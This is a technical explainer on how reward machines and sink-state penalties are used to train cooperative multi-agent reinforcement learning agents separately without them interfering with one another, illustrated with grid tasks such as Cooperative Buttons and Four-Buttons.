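# Accident-avoidance rewards in decentralised multi-agent training

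## Learning agents, team tasks and reward machines

Accident-avoidance rewards are penalties that designers add to an agent's training so that it does not disrupt a teammate's part of a shared task while doing its own. They are used in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several robots or software agents learn by trial and error to complete a task together. Designers often split such a task and train each agent alone on its share because learning is faster that way, but the agents can then interfere with each other when they work together.

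Suppose two robots work in the same building. One has to carry a box to a spot in a doorway, and the other has to fetch something from the room behind it. The first robot delivers its box, collects its reward and stops, since the reward gives it no reason to move again. It is now blocking the only way through, so the team fails even though the first robot has done its own task perfectly.

Researchers who plan routes for groups of robots know this case well. *Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2019), which sets out the field's definitions and benchmarks, notes that most earlier work assumed a robot waits at its target until every other robot has arrived, so it conflicts with any later path through the same spot. One solution is to design the floor plan so that waiting robots leave a route for others. *Complete Decentralized Method for On-Line Multi-Robot Trajectory Planning in Valid Infrastructures*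 (2015) calls a layout valid if a robot standing at one endpoint can never cut off travel between the others, much as people usually leave room around an office desk for colleagues to get past. *From Theory to Practice* (2025) gives parking lots and fulfilment warehouses as examples of places built on this principle. If a destination is in a doorway, which breaks the principle, a planner with a map can spot the problem in advance, but a learning agent usually starts without a map, and its behaviour depends on the rewards it has received.

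### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, and then receives a new state and a numerical reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected sum of future rewards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1. *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Neary, Xu and colleagues, 2021) uses γ = 0.9 in its experiments, so a reward of 1 that is ten steps away counts for about 0.35 now. Discounting therefore favours the quick route to a reward, even if that route interferes with another agent's work.

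Q-learning is a simple method for finding a good policy. The agent keeps a table of estimates q(s, a), each of them a guess at the discounted reward it will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on. After every step it adjusts one entry:

q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and the learning rate α sets how far the new experience moves the old estimate. The agent prefers the action with the highest entry in the table. The formula has no other inputs, so if an action harms a teammate and the harm changes neither r nor the states that the learner visits, the table will never reflect it.

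The usual model for teams is the cooperative Markov game. Each agent has a local state and a set of actions, all agents act at the same time, and the whole team shares one reward function. Neary and colleagues also assume independent dynamics, meaning that one agent's actions do not change the effects of another's. The probability of the next joint state is then a product with one factor per agent, p₁(s₁′ | s₁, a₁) × … × p_N(s_N′ | s_N, a_N). Taken literally, this assumption lets two robots pass through each other, so the model cannot represent one robot blocking another in a doorway.

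### Events and reward machines

In many tasks, the reward depends on what has already happened. For example, an agent may earn a reward for arriving at an office only if it picked up coffee first. A reward based only on the agent's present position cannot express this. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) introduced the reward machine for such tasks in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*.

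The machine works on events, which are named high-level happenings such as "coffee picked up" or "yellow button pressed". A labelling function connects them to the environment. It takes the low-level situation, for instance an agent's coordinates on a grid, and reports which events are occurring. In the version that Neary and colleagues use for teams, a reward machine consists of

- a finite set U of states, which stand for stages of the task, with an initial state u_I;
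- a finite set Σ of events;
- a transition function δ, which gives the next state for a state and an event;
- an output function σ, which gives the reward for each transition.

If δ has no entry for the current state and event, the machine stays in its current state and gives a reward of 0. Neary and colleagues use only task-completion machines, which give a reward of 1 on entering a final state and 0 otherwise.

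An agent with a reward machine chooses its actions based on the state of the environment and the state of the machine. In the same corridor square, it may need to turn left before getting the coffee and right afterwards. The Q-learning variant of Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore keeps a separate table for each machine state. Because the machine's structure is known, the algorithm can calculate what each step would have earned in any other machine state, so it updates every table after each step.

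One of their examples already contains an accident. An agent has to bring coffee to an office, and it breaks any decoration it steps on along the way. The machine has four states: no coffee yet, coffee in hand, coffee delivered, and decoration broken. Once a decoration is broken, the agent can receive no more reward. A state like this, which cannot be left and from which the task can no longer be completed, is called a sink state. The machine gives no negative reward for entering it, but the agent is deterred because it loses the reward of 1 it could still have received.

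### The Cooperative Buttons task

Neary and colleagues illustrate team tasks with a small puzzle that is now a common test case. *Synthesising Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) also uses it as a benchmark. Three agents move on a ten-by-ten grid. Each can step in four directions or stay put, and a step has a 2 per cent chance of slipping to a neighbouring square. The team succeeds when agent 1 reaches a goal location, but a red region blocks agent 1, a yellow region blocks agent 2 and a green region blocks agent 3. Pressing a button opens the region of the same colour. One agent can press the yellow or green button alone, but the red button works only if agents 2 and 3 stand on it together.

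The agents must act in a fixed order. Agent 1 presses the yellow button, which lets agent 2 through to the green button. Pressing green lets agent 3 through. When agents 2 and 3 are both on the red button, agent 1 can walk to the goal. The team's reward machine has eight states and eight events. The events are pressing each of the three buttons, reaching the goal, and agents 2 and 3 each stepping onto or off the red button.

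| Event | Stage of the task afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow button pressed | Agent 2 can reach green | 0 |
| Green button pressed | Agent 3 can reach red | 0 |
| Agent 2 steps onto red | Agent 2 waits for agent 3 | 0 |
| Agent 3 steps onto red | Both agents are on the button | 0 |
| Red button pressed | Agent 1 can reach the goal | 0 |
| Agent 1 reaches the goal | Task complete | 1 |

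As an example of a sequence that does not complete the task, Neary and colleagues give only the first three rows (yellow, green, agent 2 on red). The machine stops at the stage where agent 2 is waiting, and the team earns 0, though agent 3 could still arrive. If agent 2 steps off, the machine returns to the previous stage and agent 3 will find an empty button. The team has lost time but can try again. The Buttons machine has no sink state, so the team can recover from any setback in it.

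### Why one shared reward teaches poorly

A team reward would give each of the three agents 1 when the machine reaches its final state. This matches the designer's goal exactly, but it is a weak learning signal.

A shared reward is weak partly because agents cannot tell from it what each of them contributed, which is known as the credit-assignment problem. *Learning Symbolic Task Decompositions for Multi-Agent Teams* (Shah, Lauffer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a task called Repairs, in which two of three robots must first meet at a headquarters and the team must then visit a red and a yellow station. Suppose robots 1 and 2 meet, robot 2 visits both stations, and robot 3 never moves. All three receive the same reward, so robot 3 learns that standing still leads to reward.

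The problem grows with the team. Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, point out that a shared reward combines every agent's contribution into one number, so each agent has to learn its own effect despite noise from all the others. They analyse the standard policy-gradient method, which adjusts a policy directly in the direction that seems to raise reward. Their upper bound on the experience this method needs grows at least with the cube of the number of agents, so going from two agents to ten raises the bound at least 125-fold. This is a worst-case guarantee, and actual training may need much less experience.

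Agents also rarely receive a completion reward. Early in training, three agents acting at random will almost never carry out the six events listed in the table in order, and until they do, every entry in every table stays at zero. *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts with a reward of this type, given only when all agents have finished, and adds a reward for each agent that finishes its own task. When the researchers removed this added reward, they found that it was crucial for learning optimal policies.

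The agents also learn at the same time, so each agent's best response changes as its teammates change. Researchers call such a learning problem non-stationary. In the Buttons task, for example, waiting on the red button brings agent 2 no reward while agent 3 still wanders about, so agent 2 learns to leave. By the time agent 3 has learned to come, agent 2 may have stopped waiting, and agent 3's new behaviour goes unrewarded too.

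A single central learner controlling all three agents would avoid this, but it would have to store a value for every combination of their positions and actions. For a puzzle on a hundred squares, Neary and colleagues estimate that a three-agent policy would require storing roughly two billion values.

Giving each agent a subtask with its own reward makes it clear which agent earned the reward, and the reward comes sooner. A designer can also train each agent alone, so that its teammates' changing behaviour doesn't disrupt its learning. But an agent trained alone can't learn to deal with its teammates, for example when two meet at a doorway, and an agent rewarded only for its own subtask has no incentive to help with the others. Le and Ta trained the same algorithm with shared and with separate rewards in two versions of a foraging game. Agents with separate rewards could learn faster, especially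 in large teams, but where the game required cooperation they could settle on behaviour that was poor for the group.

### Side effects and interference

AI safety researchers have long studied a related problem called side effects, which are changes that an agent causes and that its task reward neither rewards nor penalises. Most of the early research looked at one agent and its surroundings, as the survey *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) observed. *Be Considerate* (2021) shifted attention to the others affected, and argued that an agent should consider how its actions affect their wellbeing and agency.

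Interference, unlike a side effect, means that an agent's behaviour makes a teammate's subtask slower, harder or impossible. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes warehouse robots that each move shelves without causing trouble, but block people's way when several carry large shelves through a narrow corridor at once. The paper assumes that these side effects do not keep any robot from finishing its task, so the example has a bad side effect but no interference between teammates. Interference can also occur without a side effect, as when a robot's reward requires it to occupy a space, just as its designer intended, and this holds up a teammate. Many cases involve both, like the robot that stops in the doorway.

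Interference can take the form of a harmful event. If a second robot in the coffee office has the job of dusting the decorations, a careless step by the coffee carrier can destroy its teammate's work. The event set includes this as "decoration broken", which is harmful whenever it happens, so a reward machine handles it easily. Varricchione and colleagues, for example, build machines that move to an error state as soon as an event violates a condition the team must maintain.

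Physical blocking is harder to capture. In Repairs, both stations lie inside a hazardous region that admits only one robot at a time. Shah and colleagues describe how robot 3 can enter, finish its subtask at the yellow station and have no incentive to leave, while robot 2 still needs the red station and cannot get in. They also trained agents in a version of the cooking game Overcooked where the pot stands in a narrow corridor, and the agent that puts in the last onion must get out before its partner can plate the soup. In both cases, the obstructing agent stays where it is without triggering a forbidden event, and the reward machine stays in its current state. The designer of Repairs could not simply add an event for the obstruction, because nobody knows beforehand that the hazardous region exists.

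*Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* (Corazza, Partovi Aria and colleagues, 2025) describes the Generator Task, in which the same action can complete the task or ruin it, depending on when it happens. During a flood, agent 1 has to close a leaking pipe and unlock a door, in either order. Agent 2 waits for the door to be unlocked and then starts a generator. If the generator starts before the pipe is closed, the team's reward machine enters a sink state. A blanket penalty on starting the generator would be useless, because the task requires it. Agent 2 can't tell when starting it is safe, because it learns that the door is open but not whether the pipe is closed. Agent 1 can prevent the failure by always closing the pipe first, but its own instructions give it no reason to prefer that order.

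## Training each agent without its teammates

Neary and colleagues proposed decentralised Q-learning with projected reward machines (DQPRM), which trains the members of a team one at a time. Several later methods build on it. DQPRM derives a smaller reward machine for each agent from the team's, then trains each agent by Q-learning in an environment that contains none of its teammates. The agents first act together after training, when the team has to do the whole task.

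### Choosing local event sets

The designer first chooses which events each agent's subtask takes into account. These events form the agent's local event set. Every event in the team's machine must be in at least one agent's set, and an event in several sets is a shared event. Each agent observes only its own state and the events in its set.

In Cooperative Buttons, agent 1's set contains three events, which are the yellow button being pressed, the red button being pressed and the goal being reached. Agent 1 presses the yellow button itself, and needs the red button event because it signals that its path is open. The set leaves out the green button and agents 2 and 3 stepping on and off the red button, because these are only intermediate steps towards the red button being pressed. Neary and colleagues chose the sets by hand, though later researchers automated the choice.

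### Merging the stages an agent cannot tell apart

The next operation, projection, turns the team's machine into one agent's smaller machine. It follows two rules:

1. If an event outside the agent's set leads from one stage to another, merge the two stages.
2. If the same event in the agent's set leads out of two merged stages, merge the stages it leads to.

The first rule reflects what the agent can observe. If agent 1 receives no information about the green button, it cannot know whether the team is at the stage before green or after it. The second rule keeps the smaller machine deterministic. Without it, the same event could lead from one merged stage to two different stages.

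For agent 1, the rules apply to the eight stages of the Buttons task, numbered 0 to 7. Stage 0 is the start, stage 1 comes after the yellow button is pressed, and stage 2 comes after the green one is pressed. In stage 3 only agent 2 is on the red button, in stage 4 only agent 3 is, and in stage 5 both are. Stage 6 comes after the red button is pressed, and stage 7 is the goal. Pressing the green button connects stages 1 and 2, so they merge. Agents 2 and 3 stepping on and off the red button connects stages 2 to 5, so these merge too, making stages 1 to 5 a single stage. The second rule changes nothing here, because each remaining event leaves from only one of the original stages.

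Agent 1's machine therefore has four stages. It moves from the first stage to the second on yellow, to the third on red and to the last at the goal. Reaching the last stage gives a reward of 1. The agent's subtask is to press yellow, wait for red and walk to the goal. The same rules produce the other two machines.

| Agent | Local event set | Stages after merging | Subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yellow, red, goal | 0; 1–5; 6; 7 | Press yellow, wait for red, go to the goal |
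| 2 | Yellow, green, agent 2 on or off red, red | 0; 1; 2 and 4; 3 and 5; 6 and 7 | Wait for yellow, press green, stand on red until it works |
| 3 | Green, agent 3 on or off red, red | 0 and 1; 2 and 3; 4 and 5; 6 and 7 | Wait for green, stand on red until it works |

A merged stage counts as final if it contains any final stage of the team's machine. Stages 6 and 7 merge for agents 2 and 3 because reaching the goal is not in their sets. Both agents therefore collect their reward as soon as the red button works, whether or not agent 1 reaches the goal.

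A badly chosen set of events can leave a necessary step out of an agent's subtask. Neary and colleagues give the example of leaving yellow out of agent 1's set. Stage 0 then merges with stages 1 to 5, so agent 1's machine no longer requires it to press anything. Agent 1 would wait for its teammates to press a red button they can't reach.

### Checking that the subtasks add up

To catch such mistakes, Neary and colleagues compare the team's machine with the parallel composition of the smaller machines, which runs them all side by side. A stage of the composition lists the current stage of each machine. An event that only one agent has in its set moves only that agent's machine. A shared event moves the machines of all the agents that share it, but only if each of those machines has a transition for it from its current stage. Otherwise none of them moves. The composition finishes when every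 machine has finished.

The split is valid if this composition is bisimilar to the team's machine. Two machines are bisimilar if it is possible to pair up their stages so that

- the two starting stages form a pair;
- final stages pair only with final stages;
- whenever one machine of a pair can follow an event, the other can too, and the stages they arrive at are again a pair.

Someone who saw only the events and the rewards could never tell which of the two machines was running. In the Buttons task, the smaller machines have 4, 5 and 4 stages, which makes 80 possible combinations. Only eight of these can be reached from the start, and they match the team's eight stages one for one, so the split is valid.

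The first theorem of Neary and colleagues follows from this. Let ξ be a sequence of events, and let P_i(ξ) be ξ with the events outside agent i's set deleted. If the split is valid, ξ completes the team task exactly when, for every agent i, P_i(ξ) completes agent i's subtask.

A standard algorithm for comparing finite-state machines can perform the check. Its running time is proportional to the number of events times the total number of stages in the two machines. The composition can grow quickly, though, since each added agent multiplies the composition's possible stages. If a split fails, Neary and colleagues suggest giving the agents more events and checking again.

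In the Generator Task, both agents can complete their subtasks even though the team fails. Corazza and colleagues give a sequence in which agent 1 unlocks the door, agent 2 starts the generator, and agent 1 then closes the leaking pipe. Agent 1's subtask involves only the door and the pipe, and agent 2's involves only the door and the generator, so both subtasks are complete. The team's machine, however, is in its sink state because the generator started during the flood.

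This follows from the merging rules. The pipe is not in agent 2's set, so the stage where the door is open and the pipe still leaks merges with the stage where the pipe is closed. Starting the generator leads to the sink state from the first stage and to success from the second. The second rule then merges the sink state with success, and the merged stage counts as final. Agent 2 would therefore earn a reward of 1 for starting the generator whether or not the pipe still leaks. Corazza and colleagues could accept this split only by adding knowledge about which orders of events the environment allows.

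The check compares events only with other events. It doesn't account for the floor plan or how the agents move, so a split can pass even if the agents following it would block each other in a corridor.

### Training alone, running together

Each agent now trains on its own machine. The agent keeps one Q-table per stage, as in the single-agent method of Toro Icarte and colleagues, and a training episode ends when the agent completes its subtask.

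Shared events are difficult to handle when an agent trains without its teammates. When agent 2 stands on the red button, its position alone doesn't determine whether the button works, because that also depends on agent 3. Each agent therefore has a local labelling function that reports any event that could be happening, given the agent's position and the stage it is in. If the event is shared, the training program decides at random whether the teammates have done their part. In the experiments, the event took effect with probability 0.3 each time. Alechina and Logan, in *MARL with Reward Machines*, note that an agent observes some events that it cannot cause, and that the trainer has to inject these. Pressing the yellow button is such an event for agent 2, which in training waits until the program announces that someone has pressed it.

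With a probability of 0.3 per step, the average wait is 3.3 steps, and about 3 per cent of waits last more than ten steps. Neary and colleagues call this an optimistic approach in which each agent learns to work with "idealized teammates". During training, the help an agent needs always comes, usually soon, whereas in the real task agent 3 has to cross part of the grid before it can join agent 2 on the red button.

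After training, the agents act together, each following its own tables and tracking its own machine. When an agent's labelling function outputs a shared event, the agent checks with every teammate that shares the event, and the event counts only if all their labelling functions output it too. The agents need no other communication. The team's machine determines whether the team has succeeded.

### What the guarantee covers

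If the split is valid, the labelling functions fit together and the agents synchronise on shared events, the team's probability of success has a lower and an upper bound:

max{0, V₁ + … + V_N − (N − 1)} ≤ V ≤ min{V₁, …, V_N}

Here V is the probability that the team completes its task and V_i the probability that agent i completes its subtask. The upper bound holds because the team can't succeed more often than its least reliable member. The lower bound is the worst case, in which no two agents ever fail on the same attempt. The team is certain to succeed if every agent is, but if three agents each succeed 95 per cent of the time, the team succeeds between 85 and 95 per cent of the time. With ten such agents the lower bound falls to 50 per cent, and with ten agents at 90 per cent it is zero.

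Neary and colleagues define the values V_i for the whole team acting together, but a designer who has just finished training has measured them for each agent alone. Suppose the first robot delivers its box, then parks in the doorway and blocks the second robot. In the team, the first robot completes its subtask with probability 1 and the second with probability 0, so the bounds correctly give the team a success probability of 0. In isolated training, both robots scored 1, and using those values in the formula would wrongly give the team a success probability of 1.

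Varricchione and colleagues prove the same bounds for their own machines and conclude that training agents individually rather than together does not affect the probability of completing the task. This is safe to assume only where the agents cannot interfere with each other.

The bounds also do not account for how long a team takes, because they apply to undiscounted rewards. A team that finishes after 900 steps counts as much as one that finishes after 40. An agent that delays its teammates without preventing them from finishing does not change any term in the formula.

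### The 2021 experiments and what has changed since

Neary and colleagues tested the method on Cooperative Buttons and on two versions of a rendezvous task, one with two agents and one with ten. In a rendezvous task, all agents must stand on a specific square at the same time, and then each goes to its own goal. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps. The researchers ran each algorithm ten times per task and reported the median number of steps the trained team needed to finish.

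There were three baselines. A central learner treated the team as a single agent. In independent Q-learning, all the agents learned at the same time, and each treated the others as part of the environment. Hierarchical learners also learned at the same time, but chose between ready-made options such as "go to the yellow button". The independent and hierarchical learners had extra memory to record, for example, which buttons the team had already pressed.

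In the two-agent rendezvous, DQPRM reached a successful policy more than ten times faster than the central learner, while the hierarchical learners did slightly better than DQPRM. With ten agents, DQPRM learned quickly, but neither the independent nor the hierarchical learners found a successful policy in the training steps allowed. The central learner was run only on the two-agent task because of the memory it needs. In the Buttons task, DQPRM's team finished 20 steps sooner than the hierarchical team. Neary and colleagues think this is probably because the options they gave the hierarchical agents left out the best routes.

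These results show that the method learns faster when teammates rarely need each other, which is the case it was designed for. They could not have revealed agents blocking each other, because agents in these grids must be able to share a square. The rendezvous requires ten agents to stand on one square, and the red button requires two.

Later work has replaced most of the 2021 set-up. Corazza and colleagues repeated the Buttons comparison with a central learner, which did not converge within a million steps on a computer with about 500 gigabytes of memory. Shah and colleagues replaced the Q-tables with neural networks and found that agents with subtasks still did better than agents that each received the whole task, in every environment they tried, including Buttons. Their agents trained together, however, so this result supports splitting the task but is not evidence for training each agent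 alone.

Designers also no longer need to write every machine by hand. *Learning Reward Machines in Cooperative Multi-Agent Tasks* (2023) splits a team task into subtasks and learns the machines for them. Varricchione and colleagues generate both the team's machine and the individual ones from a logical description of the task. Their construction guarantees that the machines agree, so the bisimilarity check is unnecessary. They also extended the rendezvous task to 25 agents and trained agents separately in WaterWorld, where pursuers move continuously through a two-dimensional box to catch moving targets.

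### What a lone agent never experiences

DQPRM assumes independent dynamics, but Corazza and colleagues let an agent's movements also depend on the stage of its own reward machine. This allows for the coloured regions, which open when a teammate presses a button and which strict independence would rule out. When agent 2's machine registers the yellow button, for example, the yellow region opens for agent 2. A teammate can therefore affect an agent's surroundings only through an event in that agent's set. Training leaves out anything else a teammate does, such as standing in the way.

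The robot that parks in the doorway never acted in the finished stage during training, because its episodes ended on delivery. No reward follows that stage, so all the table entries for it are zero, and moving out of the doorway has the same value as staying. Neither a larger reward for delivering the box nor longer training would change this.

The second robot never found the doorway occupied during training, so it has not learned to wait, take another route or signal to the first robot. If it can observe only its own position, it can't tell whether it failed to move because the doorway was blocked or because it slipped.

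Varricchione and colleagues define an agent's lone environment by averaging equally over every combination of its teammates' positions and actions. On a grid of a hundred squares, a teammate is in the doorway about one time in a hundred. A robot trained this way would learn that moving through the doorway rarely fails and that trying again usually works, which is wrong if its teammate always stops there.

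Isolated training also hides delays. Suppose agent 1 had to press a blue button as well as the yellow one, in either order, and agent 2 needed only the yellow one to be pressed. Trained alone, agent 1 would choose the order with the shorter walk, since it can't learn that agent 2 is waiting. If that order put blue first, agent 2 would be idle until agent 1 had pressed both buttons.

An agent trained alone does not know how far the team has got with the overall task. In one version of an experiment, Shah and colleagues withheld this information from agents that trained together. These agents largely failed at Repairs, where a robot has to leave the hazardous region before a teammate can enter. They learned more slowly and less reliably in the Overcooked kitchen with the narrow corridor. Withholding the information made no significant difference in the environments where agents could not obstruct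 each other, including Buttons. The experiment does not measure the effect of isolation itself, because these agents still shared an environment during training, whereas an agent trained alone also never encounters teammates who obstruct it.

### Which interference can appear as an event

When an agent trains alone, its teammates' interests can affect its training only through its reward machine, so it can learn to avoid only the kinds of interference that an event can represent.

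A harmful event, such as breaking a decoration that a teammate has to dust, can still occur when an agent trains alone, because the decoration is part of the environment and the agent's own position is enough to detect that it has stepped on the decoration. However, the event has to be in the agent's local event set. If the designer leaves "decoration broken" out of the coffee carrier's set, the event still leads to the sink state from both the stage without coffee and the stage with it. The first merging rule then combines these two stages with the sink state, so the carrier's machine doesn't record whether the carrier has the coffee, and the split fails the check.

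The duster needs the event in its set for the same reason, so the event is shared. Applied literally, the training procedure would let a shared event take effect only 30 per cent of the time. The carrier could then step on a decoration without consequence in 70 per cent of cases, while a detour of four steps, with γ = 0.9, would reduce its reward to about 66 per cent of what it would otherwise be. It would learn to walk over the decoration, and in the team every such step would break one. A designer can avoid this by making harmful events take effect every time, since the random delay is only meant to imitate teammates who have yet to do their part.

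Agent 2's solo training only partly captures a mistimed action, such as starting the generator too early, because agent 2's set includes the generator but not the pipe. Adding "pipe closed" to the set would solve the problem, because agent 2's machine would then distinguish the sink state from success. The training program would announce the closed pipe after a random delay, and agent 2 would learn to wait for it. In the team, however, agent 1 would have to report the repair, which the Generator Task does not allow. The designer would also have to know in advance which order is dangerous.

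Physical blocking takes two agents, so it can't occur in an environment with only one. A designer could define an event such as "robot 1 is in the doorway", which depends only on robot 1's position, and make it lead to a sink state. But robot 1 would then fail whenever it stopped there, even if no other robot needed to pass. If its box belongs in the doorway, it could never complete its subtask. The designer would also have to know about the doorway beforehand, which rules out this remedy for the hazardous region in Repairs.

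## How an accident-avoidance reward machine works

Neary and colleagues had the designer choose each agent's event set by hand, and the lowest reward in their machines was 0. Smith, Neary and Topcu (2023) changed both in *Automatic Decomposition of Reward Machines for Decentralized Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. Their method chooses the event sets by search and adds a sink state to each agent's machine, with a reward of −1 for events that count as accidents. Shah and colleagues, who call this method ATAD, describe how it works and build on it.

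### Searching for the event sets

The search goes through the possible ways of handing out the events in the team's reward machine. It keeps the splits that pass the bisimilarity check, which ensures that completing every subtask also completes the team task. By the description of Shah and colleagues, each of these splits then gets a score, which is higher if

- the agents' event sets are small on average;
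- the sets are similar in size;
- the events have high utility for the agents that receive them, where utility is a number the designer supplies for each pairing of an agent with an event.

The search needs the size score because the check alone would accept a split that gives every agent every event. Each agent's machine would then be a copy of the team's, and no agent would have its own subtask. The balance score discourages splits that leave some agents idle. With four events and two agents, the average is two events per agent whether each agent gets two or one agent gets all four, so only the balance score favours the even split.

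If every event must go to at least one agent, a team of three has seven options per event (three single agents, three pairs and the whole team), so the eight events of Cooperative Buttons allow 7⁸ splits, or about 5.8 million. A designer can reduce this number by listing required events, which a particular agent's set must include, and forbidden events, which it must exclude.

For Cooperative Buttons, Shah and colleagues did not allow any agent to be assigned the events of a teammate stepping onto or off the red button. Those four events could then go only to the agent that stepped, which left four other events to assign and 7⁴ = 2,401 possible splits. In Repairs, they likewise did not allow any robot to be assigned the events of a teammate arriving at or leaving headquarters, and they required every robot to have the signal sent once two robots have met there. Only the events for the two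 stations could still be assigned freely, which left 49 possible splits.

A forbidden event here is one that the agent's subtask must not take into account, whether or not the agent can cause it. For instance, robot 1 cannot make robot 2 arrive at headquarters. These lists also require no knowledge of the floor plan.

The scores for size and balance depend only on how many events each agent has, not on which agent is better placed for a job. Swapping two agents' sets therefore leaves both scores unchanged. If one agent starts next to the yellow button and the other next to the blue one, the search may send each of them across the grid to the other's button.

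Shah and colleagues found that such ties affect results. They compared ATAD, which fixes the split before training, with their own method, which tries ten candidate splits during training and learns which works best. They ran both in five environments with five random seeds each. ATAD picked arbitrarily among the splits with the highest score. It did well when it picked the best split, but its results varied more from run to run than those of their method, and it earned less reward in all five environments.

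The comparison left out the designer's utility numbers, the only part of the score that could have broken the ties between splits. This fits the researchers' assumption that nobody knows the environment in advance. A designer who knows where the buttons are could expect ATAD to perform better than it did in this experiment.

### What the sink state adds

In an ordinary subtask machine, an event outside the agent's set has no effect, so an agent that breaks something on its way to the goal earns as much as one that doesn't. An accident-avoidance machine instead moves to a sink state when an accident happens. The agent receives −1 on entering the sink and nothing afterwards.

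The penalty comes on top of the lost reward of 1. Without a sink, it would deter accidents less. An agent penalised 0.1 for an accident could carry on and still finish with 0.9, so it might accept the accident to save time. With a sink, the same accident would leave it with −0.1.

The penalty also affects how soon an agent learns. Neary and colleagues use a learning rate of 0.8, so if stepping onto a decoration gives −1, one accident lowers the table entry for that step from 0 to −0.8. Their agents choose each action with probability proportional to exp(q/0.02), where q is its table entry. An action at −0.8 is about 10¹⁷ times less likely than one at 0, so after a single accident the agent will practically never take that step from that square again.

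If the sink gives a reward of 0, the entry stays at 0 after the accident. Early in training every other entry is also 0, so the agent has no reason to avoid breaking the decoration. It begins to avoid this only after it has completed its subtask and the value of the reward for doing so has spread back through the table to the safe steps nearby. In a long task, this can take many episodes.

An accident also uses up much of an episode, because the algorithm of Neary and colleagues ends an episode early only when the agent reaches a final stage. An agent that enters a sink at step 5 of a 1,000-step episode spends the other 995 steps there. It can still learn from those steps, because each one also updates the tables for the other stages.

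### Which events count as accidents

Shah and colleagues define a subtask machine so that it moves to the sink on any event that belongs to no agent's local event set. Shah's doctoral thesis, *Learning to Solve Long-Horizon Tasks with Formal Logic and Structured Feedback* (2026), includes the same work and repeats this definition. However, the guarantee that Neary and colleagues prove for a valid split requires every event in the team's machine to be in at least one agent's set. If both rules applied to the same events, no event could lead to the sink.

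One way to resolve this is to let the search leave out some events. Shah and colleagues describe it as looking for "a subset of events" that still gives a valid split. Any event left out would be an accident for the whole team. "Decoration broken" is a natural candidate, since no agent needs it to happen. The search would have to remove the event from the team's machine before merging stages, because otherwise the stages before and after the accident would merge. But the coffee carrier and the duster would no longer share the event, so there would be no reason for the training program to let it take effect only 30 per cent of the time.

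Leaving events out weakens the guarantee so that it holds in only one direction. If the split is valid for the remaining events and every agent completes its subtask, then the team task is complete and no accident has happened. The reverse no longer holds, because the team might succeed in a way the search has ruled out. For example, a door might open with either a lever or a keypad, and the search might assign the lever to agent 1 and the keypad to no agent. An agent that uses the keypad then enters its sink, even though the door opens.

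The other possibility is that events outside the agent's own set lead to the sink, including those that belong to a teammate. The sets can then cover every event, as the guarantee requires, and an agent learns not to press its teammates' buttons. The machine must count only the events that its own agent causes, because otherwise agent 1 would enter its sink as soon as agent 2 did its job. This problem doesn't arise in isolated training, where no other agent is present to cause events.

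The literal definition is the published one, but the thesis does not independently confirm it because Shah is an author of both works. The choice of definition matters whenever an agent can trigger an event that a teammate is supposed to trigger.

| What the agent does | Sink for events in nobody's set | Sink for events outside the agent's own set |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks a decoration, an event in nobody's set | Accident | Accident |
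| Presses a button in a teammate's set | No effect | Accident |
| Presses its own button at the wrong time | No effect | No effect |

Neither rule covers an agent that presses its own button too early. To cover that case, the team's machine must already have its own sink, which the agent's smaller machine can inherit.

### The Four-Buttons task

Shah and colleagues use a task with such a sink, called Four-Buttons. Two agents on a ten-by-ten grid have to press a yellow, a green, a blue and a red button, in any order as long as yellow comes before red. If an agent presses red before yellow, the team's machine enters a sink and the team can no longer succeed.

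Suppose agent 1's set contains yellow and red, and agent 2's contains green and blue. Merging the stages that agent 1 can't tell apart gives it a machine with four stages, including the sink. The rewards below include the penalty of −1.

| Agent 1's stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing pressed | Yellow | Yellow pressed | 0 |
| Nothing pressed | Red | Sink | −1 |
| Yellow pressed | Red | Finished | 1 |

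When agent 1 trains alone, it observes its own position and the stage of this machine. The red button is the worst square before the agent has pressed yellow and the best one afterwards. The agent can learn both values because it keeps a separate table for each stage. It can also learn the danger without having an accident, because when it steps onto red after pressing yellow, the algorithm of Neary and colleagues also calculates what the same step would have earned before yellow and enters the penalty in the table for that earlier stage.

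Agent 1 therefore learns to go to yellow and then to red. If the red button lies on the straight line to yellow, the agent walks around it, which takes two extra steps. Shah and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.97 for this task, so the detour reduces the final reward by about 6 per cent, whereas stepping on red on the way would lose all of it.

Red is not in agent 2's set, so the first merging rule combines the starting stage with the sink. Yellow isn't in its set either, so the stages before and after yellow merge too. Eventually every stage of the team's machine, including the final stage, merges into one. Agent 2 then counts as finished before it has moved, so the split fails the check.

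A designer can fix this by putting yellow and red in both agents' sets, along with green for agent 1 and blue for agent 2. Both machines then contain the sink, and agent 2 can learn to avoid red until someone has pressed yellow. As with any harmful event that agents share, pressing red early would have to take effect every time in training.

Another solution is to remove the sink from the team's machine before splitting it, so that pressing red early has no effect there. The original split, with two buttons for each agent, then passes the check. After the split, the danger has to be added back to the agents' machines as a transition, and what agent 2 learns depends on how an accident is defined.

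If only events in no agent's set lead to the sink, agent 2's machine doesn't respond to red, because red belongs to agent 1. Agent 2 will walk across the red button if that is the shortest way to blue. This does no harm when agent 2 trains alone, but in the team it ruins the task whenever agent 2 reaches the red button before agent 1 has pressed yellow.

If the sink covers everything outside the agent's own set, agent 2 learns never to step on red. This protects the team whatever agent 1 is doing, but agent 2 also avoids red after agent 1 has pressed yellow, when stepping on it would be harmless. If agent 2 slips onto red then, the team is closer to success, but agent 2's machine enters its sink. All the table entries for the sink are 0, so agent 2 now moves at random and may never press its remaining buttons.

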